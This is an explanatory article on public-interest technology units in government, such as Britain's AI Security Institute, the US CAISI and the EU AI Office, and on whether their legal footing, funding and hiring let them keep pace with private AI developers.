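# Public-interest technology units in government and whether they can keep pace with private AI development

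## What government technology units are and how they came to test AI models

A public-interest technology unit is a team of technical specialists inside government that builds, buys or judges technology for the public's benefit. Governments have created two kinds since about 2010. Digital service teams, such as Britain's Government Digital Service, build and repair the websites and software people use to renew a passport or claim a benefit. AI testing bodies, created from 2023 on, measure what advanced AI models can do and how well the models' safeguards hold. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. All of them are much smaller than the companies whose work they examine. Because those companies release new models every few months, people who study the testing bodies often ask whether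 they can work fast enough to make a difference.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "public-interest technology" deliberately echoes "public interest law", the practice of representing people and causes that the market for lawyers leaves out. American foundations promoted both fields. *Here to There* (2018), a Freedman Consulting memo on what the newer field could learn from the older one, describes how the Ford Foundation began in the late 1960s to fund legal clinics, establish litigation groups such as the Native American Rights Fund, and commission studies of how public interest lawyers could support themselves. The United States had about 92 public interest law centres at the time of those studies and more than 1,000 by 2000.

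In February 2015 Ford and four other foundations formed a partnership called NetGain, which soon tried to build a public-interest field for engineers, as Ford had done for lawyers. Open Society Foundations' *Five Major Foundations Announce Groundbreaking Plans to Develop Public Interest Technologists* put the partners' grants at $18 million, though only $1.25 million of that was joint money. A report accompanying the grants, the Ford Foundation's *A Pivotal Moment* (2016), drew on 60 interviews and set out how to train and place these technologists. The Ford Foundation says it has committed more than $100 million to the field since 2016.

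A settled definition took longer. *Defining Public Interest Technology* (Eaves, Felten and colleagues, 2020) proposed "the study and application of technology expertise to advance the public interest". This expertise includes understanding the law, ethics and policy around a technology as well as the engineering, and the field includes efforts to constrain bad uses of technology. On that reading, a civil servant who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent does the same kind of work as one who rebuilds a tax form. The Ford Foundation places public interest technologists in universities, civil society and private firms as well as in government, so the government units are only part of the field.

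The comparison with law has limits, and several match difficulties these units later had. Freedman Consulting points out that lawyers learn how government works as part of their trade, and that agencies know how to use them. Neither is true of software engineers. Technologists have no defining licence, and no industry of recruiters and guidebooks to help them move between companies and public jobs. Ford's pilot projects in law also offer a warning. They became the model for a federal Legal Services Program, which won landmark cases for tenants and welfare recipients until later administrations turned it away from its original mission.

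### From websites to AI models

The British government created the Government Digital Service in 2011, inside the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the others. The team's first large product was GOV.UK, a single website that replaced the separate sites of ministries and agencies. The United States followed after HealthCare.gov, the federal site for buying health insurance, broke down at its launch in October 2013. A small group of engineers, many of them from technology companies, spent months repairing it. In 2014 the Obama administration set up two standing teams. 18F, which lasted until 2025, was an in-house consultancy at the General Services Administration that other agencies could hire. The US Digital Service was part of the Executive Office of the President.

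For these teams, keeping pace mostly meant bringing into government the methods that software companies already used every day. The obstacles were old computer systems, slow purchasing rules and departments that had outsourced their technical knowledge. Delay is a more serious problem for AI testing bodies than it was for digital service teams, because a website still works if it launches a year late, while a test report delivered a year late covers a model that few people still use.

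That second generation began in Britain. By its own account, the AI Security Institute grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and was launched at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, on the argument that the centre of government needed technical knowledge of AI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was first called the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. His statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), presented the change as clarifying that the team worked on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not police free speech or decide what counted as bias.

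The American body has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, as Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, recounts, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* billed the new version as "pro-innovation, pro-science". Then, on 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Agencies were to write "superintelligence" or "SI" instead, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*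 (2026) was using a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The shorter CAISI is the name on its assessments from before that autumn. The work has not changed with the vocabulary: where NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre's official page, lists evaluations of "SI capabilities", it means tests of the same commercial AI models as before. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency.)

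The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 to supervise general-purpose AI models, which can handle many different tasks, under the EU's AI Act. The office's role is therefore based in law. Ministers and officials created AISI and CAISI without a statute, and the two bodies get most of their access to unreleased models because companies agree to give it.

### Models, evaluations and releases

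A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The set of frontier models changes with every major release, so a testing body can never finish its work as a digital service team can finish a website.

How a company lets people use such a model affects how much control it keeps. Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Most American developers keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and let customers send requests, so they can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a better version later but cannot recall copies already downloaded, and users with some skill can remove the safeguards. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released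 on 16 June 2026. Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August and, as NIST notes, made its weights public too. Kyle's 2025 statement had committed AISI to testing models from any country, "open or closed".

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute's research list includes how much a model can help with a cyber-attack, how reliably it behaves as its makers intend and how effective its protections against misuse are. A model can do well on one of these measurements and badly on another. The methods are not yet settled. One common measure is "uplift", the difference a model makes to how well a person performs a task such as planning a laboratory procedure. Three years after the American institute's founding, NIST is still collecting public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, with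 a deadline of February 2027.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside party before a model's public release. The time between the tester's first access and the release is the testing window. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model for 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A release can also be gradual. In April 2026 Mitchell reported that Anthropic had let only about 40 organisations use its model Mythos Preview, because of its potentially dangerous hacking ability. Whether a test during such a limited release counts as "before release" depends on whether "release" means access for the first users or for the public.

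### The pacing problem

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which applies the idea to AI policy, credits it to Moses (2007) and Marchant and colleagues (2011). The argument is that new technologies arrive faster than before, while legislatures stall, agencies struggle to revise their own rules, and courts take years to decide a case. Some activities then fall under rules written for older technology, and others fall under no rules at all. Frontier models in early 2023 were close to having no rules, since no government had a body whose job was to examine them.

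Speed alone may not help, because of what David Collingridge, a British scholar of science policy, called the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can prevent a technology's harms only if they know about them while the technology can still be changed. Early on, Collingridge wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Later the harms are plain, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then people and institutions have adjusted to the technology, and groups with an interest in its survival resist changing it.

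Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem overlap but call for different remedies, though Adam Thierer, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), treats the dilemma as simply a restatement of the pacing problem. Faster lawmaking would be enough if slow law were the only problem, but on Collingridge's account, a parliament that could legislate overnight would still not know what to forbid. It would need better knowledge earlier, which is roughly what an AI testing body exists to supply. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he wanted governance that acts early and adapts as evidence comes in.

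This picture fits some AI models better than others. A model on a company's own servers stays fairly easy to change after release, at least until many businesses have built products on it. An open-weight model cannot be recalled once its weights are public, so the period in which knowledge could still guide control may last no longer than the testing window. Any test before release is also limited because it measures what a model can do under test conditions, whereas Collingridge was writing about a technology's social effects once millions of people have arranged their lives around it. Evaluators can therefore learn a good deal about a model's ability to write attack software but rather little about its effect on schools, for example.

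### What "in time" means

"Keeping pace" runs together three questions that have different answers.

1. Can government measure a model before its release? This depends on when the tester gets access, how long the testing window is, and how many people and computers the tester can put to work inside it.
2. Can the tests stay hard enough? A test reaches saturation when it is too easy to tell stronger models from weaker ones. Writing a harder one takes specialists and time, and a new model may exhaust it too.
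3. Can somebody act on a result before harm is done? The developer might delay the release or repair a safeguard, a ministry might warn hospitals and banks, a regulator might restrict sales. The testing body can seldom do any of this on its own.

A unit can succeed at one of these and fail at another. If AISI completed every evaluation a week before release, but used tests that every recent model passes, its reports would be on time but would give readers almost no help in telling which model was more dangerous. A hard, well-designed test that ends a month after release is still of some use if the model runs on the company's servers, because the company can add protections. For an open-weight model, the result can only help other people prepare. In Collingridge's terms, the first two questions concern knowledge and the third concerns control, and a government could spend heavily on knowledge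 without gaining any more control.

None of the three requires a government tester to be as large as a developer. Checking can cost less than building, and governments rely on this in other fields. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The agency doesn't need a car factory to do this, and an AI tester likewise doesn't need to train the model, which is the most expensive step. The tester can also limit itself to a few dangerous abilities, while the developer has to make the whole product work.

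The saving is smaller than the car example suggests. A crash test can use the same wall every year, but tests for frontier models have to get harder as the models improve, and a more capable model may need longer and more expensive tasks before its limits show. It is also harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. One successful attack on a realistic network proves that a model has the ability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester gave it poor tools, too little computing time or the wrong instructions. Ruling out those explanations takes repeated work by skilled people. So a government tester can be smaller than an AI company, but how much smaller depends on how much less a convincing check costs than building the model.

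## How the units are set up: legal home, mandate and lifespan

Presidents, ministers or agency heads created 18F, the US Digital Service, Britain's Government Digital Service, AISI and CAISI without legislation. In each case, they found the team some money and a parent organisation and hired the first people within months. Legislation would probably have taken years. But a successor can close, rename or move such a team just as easily, and British and American leaders did all three between January 2025 and October 2026.

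### Where a unit sits and what it may do

A small team has the most leverage over large departments when it sits at the centre of government, in the offices around a president or prime minister. The Government Digital Service began in the Cabinet Office, where it ran controls on technology spending and could hold up a department's contract or refuse it a separate website. The US Digital Service belonged to the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the president's executive office that oversees agencies' budgets. It had little power to give agencies orders, but its engineers had the White House's backing. 18F had neither spending controls nor the White House's backing. It was part of the General Services Administration, which looks after federal buildings and purchasing, and it depended on other agencies choosing to hire it.

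Amanda Clarke, a Canadian scholar of public administration, compared such teams in several countries in a 2020 article, *Digital government units*. The teams shared a belief in building in small steps, designing around the user, preferring open-source software and common platforms, and delivering something that works before writing a strategy. They differed much more in their formal authority and resources. Two teams with the same methods could therefore have very different effects, depending on whether departments were free to ignore them.

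Ines Mergel's 2019 article *Digital service teams in government* describes the teams as technology units that governments place outside the offices of their chief information officers, who normally run a department's IT. The teams are meant to respond faster than those offices can, but the arrangement also creates a second technical authority alongside the chief information officer. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, examined both American teams in a 2016 report, *Digital Service Programs*. One criticism was that federal policy had not spelled out how agencies' own digital service teams should work with their chief information officers.

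The AI testing bodies started in more ordinary places: AISI in a science ministry, CAISI in a standards agency and the EU AI Office within the regulator itself. Only the EU AI Office takes part in regulation, while AISI and CAISI measure and advise. AISI also builds Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes use it, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

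Ministers have not made AISI a regulator so far. When a parliamentarian asked in October 2025 whether the government would give it binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd, who answered for the science ministry, did not promise to do so. Her reply in the UK Parliament record describes the institute's work as scientific research and leaves most AI systems to existing regulators "at the point of use". A company may talk more openly to a researcher than to an official who can fine it, but it may also stop talking. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI cannot compel anyone to share a model and that only legislation could change this.

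A mandate without a statute is also easy to expand or narrow. A single ministerial statement in February 2025 removed bias and free speech from AISI's remit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to start helping British companies that check AI systems for paying customers, which they say would need "a conscious political decision". In the same article, they warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff by, for example, becoming a research funder. AISI already offers more than £15 million in grants, so it has partly taken on that role without any change in the law.

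### Who pays, and how the teams proved their worth

18F charged other agencies for its staff's time through a revolving fund that was supposed to recover its costs. This arrangement looks attractive for a new unit because it needs no annual vote in Congress and an agency that pays is presumably getting something it wants.

18F struggled to cover its costs. The General Services Administration's inspector general reported in October 2016 that the team had lost $31.66 million between its launch in 2014 and the middle of 2016. Its staff spent more than half their time on work they could not bill for. Some of that work was useful, such as building shared tools that no single agency would have ordered, but a unit funded by fees has no natural way to pay for it.

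The Government Accountability Office was more positive about the quality of the work. It counted 32 projects that 18F had supported at 18 agencies between March 2014 and August 2015, and 13 that the US Digital Service had supported at 11 agencies in the year to August 2015. The project managers it surveyed were generally satisfied, but neither team had properly measured its own results, and the US Digital Service had set performance measures for only one of its goals. The managers' satisfaction is decent evidence that the engineers were good, but it cannot show how much money or time the government saved, since nobody compared these projects with similar ones run by ordinary IT offices.

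British figures are larger but hardly more reliable. In 2015 the Government Digital Service reported that digital and technology reform had saved £1.7 billion in the 2014–15 financial year, but this was the government's own estimate and covered work across many departments. The National Audit Office found in its *Investigation into Verify* that Verify, the team's own system for proving one's identity online, had 3.6 million users in early 2019 against a target of 25 million by 2020, and that the Government Digital Service had cut its estimate of the financial benefits by about three-quarters.

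Fees would suit an AI testing body even less than they suited 18F. An agency that hired 18F got a working website, whereas testing a model for bioweapons knowledge benefits the whole public, and only the AI companies have both money and a direct interest in the result. Governments could still charge them, as they charge drug makers, but the unit would then have to guard against becoming dependent on the firms it examines. AISI and CAISI therefore rely mainly on public money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

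CAISI has also borrowed money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Congress set up that fund to help agencies replace old computer systems and repay the loans from the savings. As a testing body, CAISI makes no such savings and sells nothing, so it can repay the loan only from a later budget.

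### Fixed terms

18F and the US Digital Service hired most of their people for limited terms, usually two years with one renewal. The special hiring rules that allowed quick recruitment imposed this limit, but many supporters also thought it was good in itself because engineers would arrive with recent experience, do a "tour of duty" and return to industry before their skills became dated. The drawback was that agencies lost knowledge of their systems when the engineers left. A benefits system may last thirty years, and the person who rebuilt its front end had often left before the second major revision.

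Short service also makes people easier to dismiss. Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office in January 2025. Meyer (2025) noted at the time, in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, that the repeal did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute. A month later, Axios and Bloomberg reported plans to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, all of them still on probation, which typically lasts a year in the US government. The institute survived, but most of its staff were on probation and could have lost their jobs in a cut that had nothing to do with AI.

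### A conversion, a closure and a merger

On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration, an executive order renamed the US Digital Service the United States DOGE Service. It also made the service the base of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting campaign associated with Elon Musk. The service's head would report to the White House chief of staff. The order also created a temporary organisation within the service, due to end on 4 July 2026.

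In February the administration dismissed about 40 of the original staff, and another 21 resigned together on the 25th. In their letter, they refused to help "dismantle critical public services". Trump's team had found the old unit convenient for the same reasons Obama's team had created it. It already had an office next to the president and sent technologists into agencies, and no statute defined their purpose.

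18F lasted a few weeks longer. Musk wrote on his social network in early February that the group had been "deleted", but it still existed then. In the early hours of 1 March, Thomas Shedd, who ran the General Services Administration's technology division, emailed staff that the agency considered 18F non-critical and was eliminating it. About 90 people lost their jobs. Former members later wrote that they immediately lost access to their computers and so could not hand over unfinished work to the agencies that had ordered it.

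In Britain, by contrast, Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, merged three other teams into the Government Digital Service in January 2025. One of them, the Central Digital and Data Office, had taken over much of the service's strategic work in 2021, so the merger partly restored what the service had lost. The Labour government had already moved the service from the Cabinet Office to Kyle's ministry after the 2024 election.

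In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science ministry, which housed the Government Digital Service. On 21 July, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the service's future home was uncertain. The next day the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned it to the culture ministry. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described technology policy as scattered across government. Burnham also scrapped the national digital identity scheme that week.

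### Speed against permanence

People often say that a unit outside the normal structures gains speed but gives up permanence. The gain in speed is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly testimony and a few rescues such as HealthCare.gov. The European Union offers a better comparison because it acted through legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, more than five years later. AISI opened in November 2023 and published its first results on commercial models in May 2024. Legal form doesn't explain the whole difference, since passing a law for 27 countries is a much larger job than testing five chatbots. Still, a government that had waited for a statute would have had no test results for most of that period.

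The record supports the claim about permanence less well. 18F had the more conventional position of the two American teams, inside an established agency and with paying customers, yet it is the one that no longer exists. The Government Digital Service has no statutory basis either, but it is now working under its seventh prime minister.

One likely reason is that the team runs GOV.UK, which every department publishes through. A minister who closed the team would immediately need someone else to run the site. 18F's projects mostly belonged to its client agencies, so few services stopped when it closed. Login.gov, the federal sign-in system that 18F and the US Digital Service had started, had become a separate programme with many users, and it continued.

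This puts AI testing bodies at a disadvantage, because they run no service that the public uses directly, and no citizen would immediately notice if one closed. Their best protection is probably that other parts of government want their findings and that AI companies have an interest in a competent outside check.

A statute would help protect a unit, though how much is uncertain. Congress gave the US Agency for International Development a basis in law in 1998, but the Trump administration still ended its operations by July 2025. A statute does give staff, companies and members of Congress a legal basis for challenging a closure in court. It also means that a president who wants to close the unit must either persuade Congress or openly defy it, both of which are harder than closing a unit by late-night email.

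### AISI as a "startup in the government"

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the civil service, but its founders designed it "like a startup in the government" to combine official authority with private-sector skill and speed. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, while its policy staff came from Downing Street, the security services and startups. The government promised it long-term funding of £66 million a year.

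The startup comparison describes how AISI is managed and has no bearing on its legal status. AISI's website calls it a directorate of the ministry, which in Britain means a group of civil servants with a name and a budget, both of which a minister can change. Being part of the ministry does give AISI advantages that a startup or an independent agency would have to develop for itself, including links to the intelligence services and a minister to argue its case. Transformer credits AISI with more influence across government than CAISI has, partly through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre.

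Some of that influence came from individuals. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, so a finding could reach Downing Street without passing through a department. She gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's part-time link to the centre of government, as vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont, the interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. By late November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed an open letter to the prime minister.

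The July reorganisation also moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the civil service, according to the department's fact sheet. AISI is now closer to the prime minister and to every department it might need to warn. It is also in the same department as the officials whose job is to increase the use of AI, and they may not welcome a report that a popular model's safeguards are weak.

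### The three testing bodies compared

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. The Commission could reorganise the office on its own, but the AI Act makes the Commission solely responsible for supervising general-purpose models. The Commission must keep doing this work unless the European Parliament and the member states amend the act.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
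| Legal basis | Executive decision, 2023; no statute | Commerce Department decision, 2023; no statute | Commission decision, 2024; enforces duties in the AI Act |
| Parent body | Cabinet Office under the July 2026 changes; before that, the science ministry | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission, directorate-general for digital policy |
| Formal powers over AI companies | None | None | Through the Commission: demand information, evaluate models, restrict sales, propose fines |
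| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (mid-2026) | Under a third of AISI's total (mid-2026, Transformer) | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff (2025) |
| Leadership | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors (November 2026) | Arvind Raman, acting director (since July 2026) | Lucilla Sioli, first director (from 2024) |

The staff figures count different things, and much of the EU AI Office's workforce does not work on testing. CAISI's line on leadership understates the turnover. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and Raman has since done the job while also running NIST. ABC News found in November that the centre still had no permanent head.

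### Bills to put CAISI into law

Several members of Congress want to codify CAISI, which means writing its existence and duties into a statute. The bill that has advanced furthest is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), whose stated purpose is continued American leadership in developing and evaluating AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House with colleagues from both parties on 18 June 2026, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later.

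The bill would rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" for everything the bill would require the centre to do and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew the right figure. According to Transformer, a House rule capped the bill's funding at $20 million.

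Obernolte also proposed lifting a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that proposal too. According to the House Science Committee, one of the changes that passed added the task of following trends in AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves.

According to PRIA, an unofficial bill tracker, the section that codifies the centre would expire five years after enactment. If the bill had become law in December 2026, the centre's legal basis would have run out in December 2031, about two months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money. A sunset forces Congress to reconsider the centre, which is reasonable when the technology changes so fast, but it also allows opponents to end the centre's legal basis by letting the section expire.

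A more ambitious plan is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. It would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft would also override many state AI laws. According to Transformer, most Democrats found the override too broad, which all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

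Its sponsors have since tried to pass it in pieces. One piece, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September.

Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two colleagues introduced the Senate's version, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 26 February 2026, two years after a similar bill cleared committee but went no further, MeriTalk noted. It would codify the centre inside NIST and keep most of its work voluntary. It would also extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

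None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records no step for the AI Security and Innovation Act after the committee vote of 25 June. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The committee vote was unanimous, so the five months without further progress suggest that opposition to CAISI is a smaller obstacle than its low priority and its entanglement with the much harder argument over state laws.

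### Should CAISI stay inside NIST?

NIST develops measurements and voluntary standards but does not regulate, and companies have worked with it for decades on that understanding. Howard Lutnick made this case at his confirmation hearing as commerce secretary in early 2025, praising NIST's scientists and citing its cybersecurity standards as a "light-touch model" for AI. An AI company risks less by sharing an unreleased model with NIST than with a prosecutor or a military command. A standards agency is also somewhat removed from daily politics, which matters if the public is to believe a finding that a politically favoured company's model is dangerous.

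But distance from the White House can also limit a unit's influence, as events in 2026 showed. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, apparently only days after CAISI had tested the technology. According to Transformer, presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over the decision, and the evaluations seem to have had little influence on it. Reuters reported that a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason for moving the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. By November the staff were reporting informally to a White House office, so the executive had changed CAISI's position in practice while Congress was still debating its formal status.

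The Commerce Department's mission of economic growth also creates a conflict of purpose. For this reason, some lawmakers on the science committee have discussed other departments as a home, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. Energy has national security resources and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. State and War know more about diplomacy and weapons. But each department has its own stake in the test results, and Energy and War also use a lot of computing and may want the strongest models for themselves. A military department would probably keep more of the results secret.

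The case for moving CAISI is stronger if Congress gives it new duties. Licensing auditors, as the Great American AI Act proposes, means refusing some applicants and disciplining others, and NIST has little experience of either. If CAISI continues to do only voluntary tests, moving it would solve less than advocates of the move hope. The Commerce Department itself had limited control over the Mythos decision, so a higher position within the department is unlikely to have given CAISI's testers a part in it. AISI gained its influence as a directorate of an ordinary ministry, helped by a larger staff and by people the prime minister already listened to.

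The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of whether to move CAISI to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department, and whether it needs more authority and money. The bill would also write CAISI's present role into law, though companies could still refuse its tests and officials could still ignore the results. Transformer expects that this legal footing would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre and might help it attract staff.

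## Hiring and pay compared with AI companies

A statute might make CAISI a more attractive employer, but it would not by itself speed up hiring or raise salaries. AI testing bodies recruit from the same small pool of researchers and engineers as the companies they test. The testing bodies also have to follow civil service rules meant to stop ministers and officials from giving jobs to their friends.

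### From application to first day

Recruiters at AI companies probably already know of a machine-learning researcher who is a few years past her doctorate and has published work on how AI models hide what they can do. A company might interview her, set her a technical test and make an offer that includes shares. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the British civil service, reports in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that employers in this field normally take one week from application to onboarding. It gives no data for that figure, which is more plausible for a candidate whom a company is pursuing than for an unknown applicant.

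Before anyone can apply for an ordinary civil service job, the department has to agree the grade and salary, write a job description and advertise the post. Applicants then describe their past work against published criteria. After the closing date, a panel scores the applications, interviews the best candidates and ranks them in order of merit. The department then checks the top candidate's identity, right to work and criminal record, and many posts also require national security vetting.

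Each step in hiring has a sensible purpose, but most cannot start until the previous one has finished. In the United States, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, sets a target of 80 days for the whole process, but the average in 2023 was about 100. At that speed, a company may release its next model before an agency can hire a tester for the current one.

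The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a lighter process, but it still seems to take much longer than a week. Its June 2026 advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, listed six stages, some or all of which candidates should expect: an application review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final meeting with senior leaders. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI tells applicants for non-technical jobs that they need not answer in the "STAR" format (situation, task, action, result), which many departments expect. AISI saved more time through a change in what it must do before it can appoint someone.

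### Class approvals

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, departments must choose civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. Section 12 lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them or to allow people to take part in a government employment scheme. For senior posts, a department normally needs the Commission's approval for each person it appoints by exception.

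AISI told the Commission in 2024 that it had to start work quickly to meet an urgent government goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which give a department permission to make several appointments without open competition, under fixed conditions, before it knows whom it will appoint. AISI could therefore make offers to good engineers without writing a separate case for each one.

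The Commission let AISI use the approval only for certain types of role, and required it to put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews and to report on the people it appointed. The Commission at first allowed only a small number of appointments and raised the limit as AISI's reporting improved. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of most people whom departments appoint in this way at Pay Band 2 or above. Pay Band 2 is normally director level, and a director is a senior official who may run a large part of a ministry. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025 names 15 people at AISI, including several software and research engineers. They are listed because their grade or salary reaches that level. In most departments,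 an engineer would have to become a manager to earn as much.

The exemption carries a risk of favouritism because AI safety is a small field in which many candidates already know their interviewers. Publishing appointees' names helps outsiders spot a pattern of favouritism, but only after the appointments are made. All 15 appointments were limited to 24 months. To keep someone longer, AISI would normally need the Commission's agreement or an open competition, so the exemption may only postpone some of the recruitment work by two years.

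### American shortcuts and the Tech Force

American agencies have more ways round the normal hiring process than AISI does, but each solves only part of the problem. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood describe most of them in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

- "Direct-hire authority" lets an agency skip most of the ranking rules when candidates are scarce. OPM has allowed it for technical AI jobs through 2028.
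- "Excepted service" posts are outside the competitive system altogether, and an agency can recruit a particular person for one.
- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres for a limited time, and the two employers can share the cost.

The last of these suits a professor who wants to spend a year at CAISI and then return to a laboratory. It doesn't cover employees of AI companies, who have much of the relevant experience. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for company staff, which Salvador and colleagues want Congress to extend to AI jobs across the government.

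The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, is the Trump administration's largest attempt to hire technologists quickly. It aimed to place 1,000 early-career technologists in agencies, mostly for two years. OPM advertises the jobs, tests applicants and sends a list of candidates to the agencies, which hire them and pay their salaries. Fellows earn between $150,000 and $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The US Digital Corps, an older program for similar people, starts fellows in Washington at $86,000.

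The Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, or about 35 for each of its 1,000 places. Expressing interest takes little effort, and many of these people may have been unqualified, but OPM had plenty of people to choose from. Even so, by May 2026 the programme had hired about 200 people, of whom only 10 had started work. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had originally hoped to fill all 1,000 places by the end of March.

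The number of Tech Force engineers rose to about 60 in June and roughly 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the programme was "going really well". The November total is half the target, but it compares well with earlier efforts. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, and the last Digital Corps class had 70 fellows, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. However, the Trump administration pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of government during 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW.

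Much of the delay came after OPM had found suitable people. Personnel offices were unsure which of the usual rules applied and had little experience of hiring from a central list. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained that onboarding took too long even when the candidates were ready. Pete Waterman, who directs the government's cloud security programme, wrote on LinkedIn that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring harder. His agency temporarily placed him on leave over the post.

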